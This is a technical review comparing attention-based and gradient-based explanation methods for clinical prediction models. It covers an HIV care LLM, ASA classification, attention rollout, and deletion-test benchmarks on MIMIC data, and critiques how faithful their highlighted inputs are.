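People with HIV need antiretroviral therapy (ART) for life, but many stop attending their clinic. Wei, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced language models for predicting and understanding HIV care disengagement*, adapted Llama 3.1 to identify patients in Tanzania who are likely to drop out. Their data contained 4.8 million entries on 261,192 people in the Kagera and Geita regions. The model uses entries from 2018 to 2021 to predict whether a patient will have a detectable viral load in the next 18 months, how high their risk of going without ART is over that period, and whether they will be lost to follow-up, which means missing a scheduled visit by at least 28 days.

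The researchers converted each record into sentences and labelled lists, such as a list of appointment dates, and used Llama to summarize each patient's history. They trained one version of the model on the summaries alone and another on the summaries plus the converted records. Both versions output a sentence in a fixed format, so the researchers could extract the probability of each possible word, such as "possibly" or "unlikely" before "lost to follow-up".

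For loss to follow-up, the language model with both inputs reached an AUC of 0.77 on held-out patients from Kagera and 0.71 on patients from Geita, which was not in the training data. Gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.71 and 0.65. The language model had little or no advantage on the other outcomes. For viral load, both methods reached 0.68 in Kagera and 0.64 in Geita.

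### Keywords that came from the instructions

Wei and colleagues describe attention scores as weights that indicate the relative importance of each token. In the main article, they don't specify which layers and heads the scores come from or how they pooled the scores over tokens and patients, and they refer to a supplement for the technical details. Readers need this information to interpret the chart because there are 1,024 heads that the researchers could have chosen from or averaged.

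In the version trained on summaries, the keywords with the highest scores were "sex", "age", "gaps in follow-up care", "delayed appointments", "missed appointments" and "ART adherence". The researchers suggest that these factors matter most to the predictions. A single ranking covers all three outcomes, although the model generates a separate word for each and a developer could extract separate scores.

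Four of the six keywords closely match the instructions for writing the summaries, which suggested covering "periods of missed or delayed appointments" and "changes or gaps in follow-up care related to ART adherence". Llama probably repeated such phrases in many summaries, including those of patients who attended regularly. For example, "no gaps in follow-up care" contains the same keyword as a description of a long gap. The scores may therefore partly reflect the researchers' suggested wording.

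The list also changed before publication. In the preprint, *Enhanced Language Models for Predicting and Understanding HIV Care Disengagement* (Wei, Shao and colleagues, 2025), the top keywords were "gaps in follow-up care", "delayed appointments" and "ART adherence", and did not include sex or age. Both versions of the model had the same AUCs in the preprint as in the published article. The article's main text doesn't explain why the keywords changed, and its discussion still contrasts the language model's focus on continuity of care with gradient boosting's greater reliance on demographic features. That contrast fitted the preprint's list, but "sex" and "age" now come first in the language model's list too.

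In the model with both inputs, the summary as a whole had the highest score, and Wei and colleagues conclude that it played a crucial role. The model trained on summaries alone reached an AUC of 0.76 for loss to follow-up, which gives some support to the idea that summaries are useful. But the summary repeats information from the converted record, so the model with both inputs might have done as well without it. The researchers didn't train a model on the converted records alone.

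### What the two physicians judged

Two HIV physicians in Tanzania evaluated the model on 20 patients. They read Llama's summary of each patient's record, predicted whether the patient would be lost to follow-up, and assessed the model's written justification for its own prediction, but not the attention scores.

The physicians and the model made the same prediction for 13 patients, and the physicians found the model's justifications sensible for 12 of them. They disagreed on the other seven, where the model was right four times and the physicians three times. The physicians found the model's justifications unhelpful in these cases, including the four where a good explanation could have corrected them. The physicians therefore tended to approve of a justification when they agreed with the prediction.

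Such ratings measure plausibility, as they do for the highlighted passages in medical coding. The physicians also read summaries instead of full records, so they couldn't tell whether Llama had left out something important. A justification may not be faithful even if every statement in it is true. The model is instructed to give its prediction before its reasoning, and if it does, the prediction already exists when it generates the reasons.

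### The thirty phrases behind an anaesthesia class

Before an operation, anaesthetists grade a patient's health on the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) scale, which runs from I for a healthy patient to VI for one who is brain-dead. In *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 to predict classes I to V from the notes and test results of 24,491 patients at a hospital in Taiwan.

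They explain more precisely how they obtained their attention scores. They averaged the last layer's weights over all heads, joined word pieces that had no space between them into phrases, and ranked the phrases by the attention they received from the final output token. For one patient in class III, the top 30 phrases included "cirrhosis", "nonhealing", "diabetes" and "72-year-old".

Some of the data preparation makes such a list look more medical. The researchers had removed common English words from the earlier discharge notes, so they could not appear among the top phrases. They had also used fixed rules to convert laboratory results into terms such as "anemia". The chart shows cumulative attention for each phrase. If this is a sum over the pieces of a phrase, it favours long or unusual words, which medical terms often are, because the model splits them into many pieces.

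Some tokens with high attention were "nonspecific or administrative". Chen and colleagues advise treating the analysis as exploratory, but also write that the charts confirm the model's focus on terms that mirror clinical reasoning. The article presents charts for only three patients, one each from classes II, III and IV, which is too few to confirm a general pattern.

In a separate experiment, the researchers left the anaesthesia plan out of the input, and F1 fell from 0.780 to 0.734. An anaesthetist chooses the plan partly based on how ill the patient seems, so the model could use it to infer the class the anaesthetist had assigned. The phrases that the article quotes from its attention charts don't reveal the plan's contribution, because none of them concerns the plan.

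Two anaesthetists also rated the model's written rationales for 40 patients. They found no invented facts in 86 percent of their ratings and judged 91 percent of the rationales consistent with the principles of the ASA scale. The model wrote these rationales using a different prompt than the one used to measure accuracy, so they may not explain the scored predictions.

### Five heads and a rescaled map

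Chen and colleagues average attention over heads, which hides any differences between the heads. Amirahmadi, Etminani and colleagues (2025) show the heads separately in *Trajectory-Ordered Objectives for Self-Supervised Representation Learning of Temporal Healthcare Data Using Transformers*. Their model, TOO-BERT, processes diagnosis and medication codes instead of text and has a single transformer layer with five heads. For one MIMIC-IV patient, they plot the attention between all pairs of codes in a model that predicts heart failure.

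The five maps differ and also change with the pretraining. A version pretrained only to fill in hidden codes attended mainly to the patient's latest codes. Attention was more varied in versions that were also pretrained to detect whether codes or visits were in the wrong order. Amirahmadi and colleagues interpret the varied maps as a sign that these versions learn more complex relationships. These versions also predicted heart failure in MIMIC-IV more accurately, with AUCs of 0.872 to 0.898 compared with 0.862 for the first version, but a map from one patient doesn't show that the varied attention caused the improvement.

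The colours also exaggerate the differences between weights. The original weights range from 0 to about 0.033, but the researchers rescaled each head's weights to run from 0 to 1, so the brightest square on a map can stand for about 3 percent of a code's attention. A head with weights from 0.030 to 0.033 would have the same range of colours as one with weights from 0 to 0.033.

Amirahmadi and colleagues write that attention maps give valuable insight into the model's decision-making. But a recurrent network processes the transformer's output before the model makes its prediction, so the maps cover only the first part of the calculation, even in this shallow model.

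### Why depth makes the weights harder to interpret

By Llama's last layer, 31 earlier layers have already mixed information between positions. Llama is a decoder, so each position receives information only from itself and the positions before it. In the phrase "pneumonia unlikely", the vector at "pneumonia" can't take account of "unlikely", which comes later, but the vector at "unlikely" can combine the two. Information about a whole sentence can collect at its last word or full stop in the same way, so a high weight on a full stop may mean that the model is using the sentence before it.

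Token order also affects how much attention a token can receive. Suppose every position divides its attention equally among itself and the positions before it. In a text of three tokens, the first receives a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83, the second 0.83 and the third 0.33, even though no position gives one token more weight than another. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first receives about 7.5 and the last 0.001. A score that pools attention from all positions therefore favours early tokens. In the Tanzanian study, age and sex come first in the list of converted variables, and patient summaries usually open with them. Depending on how Wei and colleagues pooled the weights, position alone could have raised the scores of both keywords.

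Some tokens also receive large weights regardless of their meaning. The softmax makes each head's weights sum to one, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. Training can shift the spare weight to a token with a very short value vector, which adds little to the head's output, as Kobayashi and colleagues found for BERT's separator token. In decoders, the first token often receives this spare weight. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks.

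A high weight on an apparently meaningless token can therefore mean either that the token is a sink, which passes on almost no information, or that it carries the content of a whole sentence. Chen and colleagues attribute their irrelevant tokens to the "probabilistic nature" of attention, but a trained model always gives the same text the same attention weights, so chance doesn't explain why a particular token ranks highly. To tell a sink from a token that carries content, they would have to examine the value vectors, or block attention to the token and see whether the prediction changed.

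### Multiplying the attention across layers

Attention rollout tries to trace the attention back through all the layers to the original tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced it. A transformer layer adds its result to the vector that was already at each position, so part of the old vector survives. Rollout represents this by mixing each layer's attention with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for every position keeping its own content. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the two parts count equally:

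$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}\,\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Here $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over its heads, and $L$ is the number of layers. Each row of $R$ divides a final position's score among the original tokens.

Take an invented two-layer decoder whose input is "sepsis", "overnight" and a final token from which it computes the risk. "Sepsis" comes first, so it can attend only to itself. The other attention weights are as follows:

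| Attention from | To "sepsis" | To "overnight" | To the final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overnight", layer 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Final token, layer 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Final token, layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A display of the last layer would highlight "overnight", which has eight times as much weight as "sepsis". But "overnight" took most of its attention in layer 1 from "sepsis". After mixing with the identity matrix, the final token's weights in layer 2 are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. In layer 1, the share from "sepsis" is 1 at its own position, 0.45 at "overnight" and 0.30 at the final token. The rollout score for "sepsis" is therefore

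$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.40 \times 0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.30 = 0.395$$

The same calculation gives 0.248 for "overnight" and 0.358 for the final token, so "sepsis" now ranks first.

This result depends on the equal mixture. If 90 percent of each vector came from its old content, "overnight" would be ahead, 0.082 to 0.072. The true share varies between layers and positions because it depends on the lengths of the vectors.

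Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the nonlinear steps between attention layers. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, says rollout assumes that token identities combine linearly according to the attention weights. It also notes that rollout agrees with gradient-based importance scores better than raw attention does. But rollout scores can't be negative, so they can't show that a token lowered the risk. Biccari and colleagues, who apply rollout to metabolic data, state that words such as "influence" in their paper refer to the rollout calculation, not the exact changes in the transformer's hidden vectors.

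*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* points out that rollout is also limited because its scores do not depend on the class being explained. In the HIV model, rollout would give the position before "possibly" or "unlikely" the same scores whichever word the developer wanted to explain.

Attention rollout also favors the first token in deep decoders. That token can attend only to itself, so rollout never moves score away from it, while each layer moves some of every other token's score to earlier tokens. In a three-token text with equal attention everywhere, rollout through 32 layers gives the first token more than 99.9 percent of the final position's score. In longer texts, the score shifts the same way but takes more layers to reach that level.

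*AtMan* (2023) tests rollout, which was designed for encoders, on generative models. On images, rollout assigned most of the attention to the last two patches, possibly because these models restrict attention to earlier positions. On questions about text passages, rollout reached an average precision of 23.1 percent. The paper's own method, also called AtMan, changes the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. It reached 73.7 percent.

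Attention flow, an alternative to rollout from the same 2020 paper, treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each original token to the output. The computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the second power for rollout, and *AtMan* rules it out for large language models.

### Tracing a clinical summary to its sources

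Attention from deep models can still be useful for some tasks. *Cite-While-You-Generate* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to add citations to clinical summaries, so that a doctor can check the source of each statement. The 519 test cases include 100 conversations between doctors and patients and 156 radiology reports, all text only. The reports come from MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays and reports. The other 263 cases are conversations with an image.

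Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, wrote the summaries. The citation method needs no extra training and works in three steps:

1. For each token of the summary, average its attention to the source text over all layers and heads.
2. Take the few source tokens with the most attention (three for Qwen) and assign the summary token to the sentence that contains most of them.
3. Cite a source sentence if enough of the summary sentence's tokens point to it. For Qwen the threshold is 16 percent, so a summary sentence of 25 tokens needs at least four.

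The researchers compared this method with two others. One uses a separate text model to find the source sentences closest in meaning to the summary sentence, and cites those. The other prompts the summarising model to cite its own sources. The table gives the results for text-only cases in percent. An exact match means the method cited all the right sentences and no others.

| Summarising model | Citation method | F1 | Exact match |
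|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Attention | 76.3 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Similar meaning | 72.1 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Model's own citations | 40.1 | 27.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Attention | 62.3 | 23.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Similar meaning | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Model's own citations | 42.6 | 23.5 |

Attention clearly worked best for Qwen. For LLaVA-NeXT, it came slightly behind similarity on F1 and was level with the model's own citations on exact matches, so the abstract's claim that it consistently outperforms both methods is too strong. The researchers also chose Qwen's settings using the same text-only cases, which probably inflates its scores somewhat.

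The pooling rule mattered far more than the choice between attention and similarity. When Yan and colleagues assigned each summary token to the sentence containing its most attended source token, F1 for Qwen fell to about 12 percent. They conclude that one token is too unstable to rely on. An attention sink could cause this drop. If almost every summary token attended most to the same source token, the method would cite the same sentence each time. With three tokens, the method can still choose a different sentence if the other two both point to it.

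No human had marked which source sentences supported each statement in these summaries, so the researchers had another language model do it. The scores therefore measure plausibility, as the physician's ratings of CAML's passages did, rather than what the summarising model used.

### Why a risk score is a harder case

When a model writes "the patient reports chest pain" in a summary, "chest pain" usually comes from a particular sentence in the source. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, so it has to carry the information from that sentence to the summary. A summary sentence has many tokens, so the citation method can ignore a few misleading ones. The reader can also check the result against the source, as in medical coding.

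In the HIV model, the prediction about follow-up depends on one word, "possibly" or "unlikely". As with death in hospital, no sentence in the record contains the answer. The model has to weigh facts that raise the risk against facts that lower it, whereas a citation only requires supporting text. The model also uses patterns learned from other patients, which are in its parameters and not in the record, so attention to the record cannot reveal them.

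The evidence for a prediction may be spread across a record. In a sample record from Wei and colleagues, one list gives the scheduled appointments and another gives the actual visits. The patient had an appointment on 4 May 2020 and came on 5 May. The model can find that the visit was a day late only by comparing the two dates. A clinician couldn't tell from a highlight on "2020-05-05" whether the model had made that comparison, or whether the delay had affected the prediction.

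Changing the record and running the model again would answer such questions more directly. To test whether sex matters as much as its attention score suggests, the researchers could replace "female" with "male" in a patient's record and summary, then compare the probabilities the model assigns to "possibly" before and after the change. They already extract these probabilities to compute the AUC, but the main article reports no such test.

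## Removing the highlighted codes to compare explanation methods on MIMIC-IV

If an explanation identifies the codes a model relied on, deleting those codes from the record should change the prediction. In March 2026, Fan and colleagues used this test to compare six explanation methods on MIMIC-IV. Gradient-weighted attention did best, and they concluded that attention can explain predictions faithfully and with little computation when developers use it properly. The swapping and retraining experiments gave much less reason to trust attention, but they tested the raw weights, without gradient weighting.

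### Nine pairs of models and tasks

Fan and colleagues trained three models on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that mostly affects people with diabetes. The models received diagnosis codes, laboratory results, and the time intervals between them, but no clinical notes.

The three models were a transformer, StageNet, and StageAttn. StageNet is a recurrent network designed to track the stage of a patient's disease, and StageAttn is StageNet with an extra attention layer. Only the transformer and StageAttn have attention, so gradient-weighted attention could be tested on six model-task pairs and the other methods on nine.

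The researchers released their code through PyHealth, an open-source library for health-record models. In the library's version of StageAttn, the attention layer comes after the recurrent part of the network, so its weights apply to vectors that can already mix information from several visits.

Fan and colleagues measured each method's comprehensiveness (the drop in predicted probability after removing the top-ranked inputs) and sufficiency (the drop when only those inputs remain). They compared the methods by the product comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency) and included a random ranking as a baseline. Because two of the methods are slow, the researchers explained only about 1,000 randomly chosen samples.

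### How gradients correct the attention weights

The winning method comes from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. PyHealth implements it in five steps:

1. Run the model on a record and store the attention matrix $A^{(\ell,h)}$ of each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$.
2. Compute the gradient $G^{(\ell,h)}$ of the output with respect to each attention weight.
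3. Multiply each weight by its gradient, replace negative products with zero, and average over the heads:

$$\bar{A}^{(\ell)} = \text{mean}_h\,\max\big(0,\; G^{(\ell,h)} \odot A^{(\ell,h)}\big)$$

4. Start with the identity matrix, $R = I$, and update it at each layer from first to last: $R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^{(\ell)} R$.
5. Read the scores from the row of $R$ that belongs to the position from which the model makes its prediction.

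After $L$ layers, the result is $R = (I + \bar{A}^{(L)}) \cdots (I + \bar{A}^{(1)})$. This resembles attention rollout, but it uses gradient-weighted attention instead of plain attention and omits the fixed half-and-half mixture.

For the three-code patient from the start of the report, the model's output is the sum of each attention weight times $w \cdot v_i$, so the gradient with respect to code $i$'s attention weight is $w \cdot v_i$.

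| Code | Attention weight | Gradient | Product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperlipidaemia | 0.665 | −0.6 | −0.399 | 0 |
| Acute kidney failure | 0.245 | 3.0 | +0.734 | 0.734 |
| Heart failure | 0.090 | 1.0 | +0.090 | 0.090 |

In a model this simple, each product is exactly its code's contribution. Kidney failure now ranks first, and hyperlipidaemia drops from first to last. In a deeper model the products are only estimates, because nonlinear steps follow the attention and a gradient describes the effect of a very small change.

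Replacing negative products with zero loses information. Hyperlipidaemia lowers the predicted risk, but it gets the same score as a code with no effect. With several heads, the score also depends on whether negative products are replaced before or after averaging. If a code's products are +0.6 in one head and −0.4 in another, replacing first gives a score of 0.3, while averaging first gives 0.1.

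MMUGL's rankings use a separate softmax for each type of data, so the attention weights on the medication codes sum to one even if the prediction doesn't depend on the medications. The gradients also help with this problem, because in that case they are zero for those weights and no medication code gets credit.

### Which version the benchmark used

Fan and colleagues cite an earlier method by the same three researchers, which Mihaila (2026) distinguishes from the later one in *Learning to Explain*. The earlier method adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each step. According to the developers' description of their code, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the method computes a relevance for each attention matrix this way and uses gradients to average the heads.

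PyHealth's code instead cites the later paper and uses the simpler rule above. Older functions that the library keeps for reference also use this rule, so the benchmark's results almost certainly apply to the simpler rule.

When a record groups its codes by visit, the library computes one score per visit and copies it to every code in that visit. If the benchmark's data had this form, a clinician could use gradient-weighted attention to rank visits but not the codes within a visit. For the many MIMIC-IV patients with only one hospital stay, all diagnosis codes would have the same score.

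The older function for StageAttn reads the scores from the row of $R$ for the patient's last visit. The identity matrix puts a 1 at that visit, so that visit will usually rank first unless another has a very large product. This could help the method in a deletion test, since recent visits are often the most informative. A ranking by recency alone would show how much it helps, but Fan and colleagues didn't include one.

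### Integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME

An ordinary gradient can miss an important input. Suppose a model's predicted risk rises from 10 to 40 percent as a patient's creatinine goes from 1 to 2, and stays at 40 percent above that. For a patient with a creatinine of 4, the gradient is zero, because a small change in creatinine would not change the predicted risk.

Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the real record $x$:

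$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

With a baseline of 1, the gradient in the example is 0.3 for the first third of the path and zero afterwards, an average of 0.1. Multiplying by the change of 3 gives 0.3, the whole rise in risk. The scores for all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for the record and for the baseline. In practice, a program approximates the integral by computing the gradient at a limited number of steps, 50 in this benchmark.

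SHAP treats the inputs as members of a team and calculates each one's Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the full set of inputs, $S$ is any subset without input $i$, and $f(S)$ is the prediction from that subset. The formula averages the effect of adding input $i$ over every order in which the inputs could be added. For example, a model might predict a risk of 0.6 if the record has a heart failure code, a furosemide prescription or both, and 0.2 if it has neither. If a record has both, deleting either one alone doesn't change the prediction. SHAP gives each a score of 0.2, because each raises the risk by 0.4 when it is added first and by 0 when it is added second.

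A record with 30 codes has more than a billion subsets, so Kernel SHAP, the version in the benchmark, estimates the values from a sample of them. LIME also makes altered copies of the record and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the predictions, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the coefficients as the explanation. Fan and colleagues used 200 copies per record, which may be too few for a patient with several hundred codes and laboratory results, since the linear model then has more coefficients than predictions to estimate them from.

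The remaining two methods are variants of gradients. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its value under a baseline input and passes the differences back through the network in a single sweep. GIM, designed for language models, changes how gradients pass through the softmax and some other components.

### The results

The table counts the model-task pairs in which each method had the higher score.

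| Method | Beat random ranking | Beat integrated gradients | Beat gradient-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – | 2 of 6 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |

Gradient-weighted attention beat every method except integrated gradients in at least five of the six pairs. Its lead over integrated gradients is much less certain. If each pair were a coin toss between the two, gradient-weighted attention would win at least four of the six about a third of the time. A count of wins also leaves out the margins, and Fan and colleagues report that integrated gradients was close behind whenever it didn't come first.

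Three methods sometimes did worse than a random ranking. DeepLIFT did so three times, always on models with attention. A developer who picked one of these methods because it was popular could therefore show clinicians highlights that are no more related to the prediction than a random selection.

The clearest advantage of gradient-weighted attention is speed. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 mortality samples would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. They report that integrated gradients was 36 percent faster than LIME, which implies a little over 40 hours. They also report that gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, which implies roughly three hours. The difference makes sense because gradient-weighted attention needs only one gradient calculation per record.

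They call SHAP and LIME computationally infeasible, but that is too strong for some uses. Three hundred hours for 137,778 samples is about eight seconds each, and a doctor looking at one patient could wait that long. The running time is a problem for researchers who want to examine a whole population. The stronger argument against SHAP here is that integrated gradients was faster and, in seven of nine pairs, more faithful.

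Gradient-weighted attention did poorly for the transformer that predicted length of stay. That model was right only 24 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for StageNet, and Fan and colleagues suspect that the model's poor training caused the problem. Poor training can't be the only cause, because the method also did worse than integrated gradients in a second pair. Nor does it excuse the method, since a faithful method should describe what a model does regardless of how well it predicts, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) point out in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a study of explanations for breast scans.

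Fan and colleagues suggest adding attention layers to recurrent models to make them easier to explain, since StageAttn predicted about as well as StageNet. That holds for length of stay (58.2 percent accuracy against 58.6). On the other two tasks, StageAttn may predict slightly worse. The AUC fell from 0.958 to 0.944 for death and from 0.860 to 0.845 for ketoacidosis, where F1 also fell from 0.168 to 0.057.

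### The missing row for raw attention

The benchmark has no results for raw attention, so it can't show how much the gradients helped. Fan and colleagues also didn't report results for attention rollout, which needs no gradients. PyHealth includes attention rollout, and its documentation describes the method as the standard baseline for methods like this one.

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, provide good evidence on raw attention, but they compare it with integrated gradients, not gradient-weighted attention. They used the first 48 hours of intensive care stays in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV to predict death, readmission within 30 days and a stay longer than seven days. They removed growing shares of the top-ranked measurements and averaged the change in the prediction. The table gives the averages over all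 tasks and both datasets for the four models with attention scores.

| Model | Raw attention | Integrated gradients | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| Same transformer, pretrained | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.007 |

Raw attention beat the random ranking on every model, so the weights carried some information about what the models used. Attention was about as faithful as integrated gradients on two models and far less faithful on the other two. In the first two rows, which share an architecture, pretraining the transformer cut the score for attention by almost two thirds but lowered the score for integrated gradients only slightly. Even if attention is faithful in one model, a developer can't assume it will be faithful in a similar one.

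In a separate test on predicting only death, raw attention even did better for the transformer without pretraining, at 0.100 against 0.086. When Yeo and colleagues applied the model to later patients from MIMIC-IV, attention scored 0.097 and integrated gradients 0.045.

Yeo and colleagues also used a standard organ-failure score to check whether doctors would consider the top-ranked measurements severe. On the pretrained transformer, a method called WinIT agreed best with that score, with an AUC of 0.611 compared with 0.549 for integrated gradients. But WinIT was less faithful to the model than integrated gradients. Removing WinIT's top measurements changed the prediction by only 0.030, compared with 0.051 for integrated gradients.

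Poolpol and colleagues directly compared attention with and without gradients, though on breast MRI scans, which differ from health records in many ways. Their model classifies scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed parts of each image in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where lower is better. A random order scored 0.512, last-layer attention 0.407 and attention rollout 0.413. Gradient attention rollout, which is closely related to the method in Fan and colleagues' benchmark, scored 0.336.

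Most of that improvement came from explaining a specific class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over all three classes and ignored the signs of the gradients, the score rose to 0.409, level with plain attention. So gradients seem to help mainly by separating evidence for the predicted class from evidence against it. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that multiplying by gradients removed most cases where the top-weighted input counted against the prediction. It may also help explain why attention and gradients often ranked the words in clinical notes so differently.

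### Deleted codes and impossible patients

All these comparisons depend on what the researchers put in place of a removed input. PyHealth uses zeros by default but also offers averages or random noise, and Fan and colleagues don't say which option they used. The meaning of a zero depends on the input. For a diagnosis code, it can mean that the code is absent. For a potassium level, it is a value no living patient has, unless the developer rescaled the results so that the average is zero.

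A record with many codes missing may resemble no real patient, so some of the drop in probability can come from the record being unusual rather than from losing those particular codes. Poolpol and colleagues show that this can badly distort a comparison. When they replaced parts of the scans with a very dark value, the random order scored 0.355 and the six methods they tested scored between 0.346 and 0.358. Almost any replacement ruined the prediction, so the test could hardly be used to tell a good explanation from a random one. When they instead blocked the model's attention to the removed parts, the random order scored 0.512 and the methods scored between 0.336 and 0.447.

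The ranking of the methods changed too. Gradient attention rollout came first with dark replacement, Grad-CAM (which applies gradients to the network's internal features) came first with two other replacement values, and the two methods tied when the researchers blocked attention. The differences between them were small, but a count of wins like Fan and colleagues' depends on such differences.

Blocking attention would also work for a transformer that reads codes, since a code that no position can attend to has no effect on the other positions. It is harder to apply to StageNet or StageAttn, where the recurrent part would still process the code. Yeo and colleagues instead replaced each removed measurement with the patient's nearest other value for the same variable. The record stays realistic, but if a patient's blood pressure was low all day, replacing one low reading with another changes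 very little, even if the model relied on that reading.

Models can also compensate for what a test removes. Suppose three codes have attention weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With all the attention on one code, the output would be 2 for the first, 2 for the second and 0 for the third. The actual output is 1.6, and the first two codes contribute 0.8 each. If a tester deletes the first code, the softmax redistributes its weight, the second code's weight rises to 0.667, and the output falls by only 0.27, to 1.33. The deletion makes the first code look a third as important as it was. Fan and colleagues call this compensation self-repair and suggest that it explains DeepLIFT's poor results on models with attention.

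Mihaila concludes from problems like these that agreement with human judgement is a sounder way to evaluate explanations. He trains a small network, ExpNet, to predict from BERT's attention patterns which words people marked as important. On three text tasks, it matched human marks better than thirteen other methods. But agreement with human marks only measures plausibility. The weaknesses of deletion tests are a reason to repeat them with several kinds of replacement, as Poolpol and colleagues' results also suggest.

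The choice of test can also favour particular methods. Integrated gradients measures the change from a baseline to the real record. If the baseline is all zeros and the test also replaces inputs with zeros, the method estimates nearly the same change that the test measures. Yeo and colleagues' own method, TI-SAE, groups a model's internal activity into clinical patterns and had the best faithfulness score on four of five models. But its training rewarded choosing patterns whose removal changed the output, which gave it an advantage in this kind of test.

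PyHealth's default treatment of patients with a low predicted risk creates another problem. For a yes-or-no outcome, the library computes gradient-weighted attention for the positive answer, such as death. If the model predicts survival, the evaluation reverses the ranking, so the codes with the lowest scores for death count as the best evidence for survival. Those codes score zero or close to it, because the method replaces negative products with zero. In the three-code example, hyperlipidaemia would tie with any code that had no effect. Signed methods such as integrated gradients don't have this problem.

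Most patients in the mortality and ketoacidosis data don't have the outcome, so this could affect most of the test. If Fan and colleagues used the default, gradient-weighted attention performed best despite this disadvantage, perhaps because of a minority of high-risk patients. Separate results for patients with high and low predicted risk would settle this.

Their combined score can also mislead when comprehensiveness is negative, which means that removing the highlighted codes made the prediction more confident. A method with a comprehensiveness of −0.10 and a sufficiency of 0.10 scores −0.09. If its sufficiency worsens to 0.50, the score improves to −0.05. This probably matters only for the weakest methods and the random ranking.

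### Integrated gradients for sequences of codes

Integrated gradients is slower than gradient-weighted attention, but it works on any model that has gradients. Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026) use it in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* to explain BERT-LER, a transformer from the drug company Sanofi that they pretrained on about half the patients in a dataset of 75 million. They preferred integrated gradients to SHAP because the number of steps doesn't grow with the length of the record.

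BERT-LER represents a laboratory result as the sum of two vectors, one for the test and one for the value's population decile. It predicted anaemia test results with an AUC of 0.910, compared with 0.800 for RETAIN. The explanations linked high red blood cell counts to normal results and some chemotherapy drugs to anaemia, which makes medical sense.

The researchers also trained a version of the model on which tests each patient had, without the values. Its AUC for anaemia fell to 0.787. The values evidently added little to predicting whether a patient would lose control of their asthma, since the AUC only fell from 0.682 to 0.676. Doctors order some tests mostly for hospital patients, so a high score for a test can partly reflect where the patient was. Each score covers the test and its value together, so a reader can't tell how much of it comes from each.

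Scores for a single drug can also be spread across several codes. Albuterol, a common asthma inhaler, appears under many codes, and Du and colleagues advise readers to interpret their scores together. Integrated gradients scores are signed and add up to a known total, so a developer could sum them by drug or disease category, much as with RETAIN's contributions. Du and colleagues instead rank individual codes.

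They acknowledge that they did not test faithfulness quantitatively. Their main evidence is agreement with medical knowledge, and two of their asthma findings show how easy it is to find such agreement. They relate the lower risk for ages 10 to 19 to studies of adolescents, but they had excluded everyone under 18, so that group could contain only people aged 18 and 19. They also find it reasonable that chronic obstructive pulmonary disease ranked highly, although they excluded patients with evidence of that disease before the prediction date, so its appearance may point to a problem with the data.

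BERT-LER's baseline is a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no real code. Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson (2026), in *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories*, argue that the lack of a principled baseline is one of two main problems with using integrated gradients on codes. They replace the zeros with the average input vector from a validation set, so the path stays closer to typical records. This raised comprehensiveness and lowered sufficiency for heart failure prediction on MIMIC-IV and early death prediction on a second dataset.

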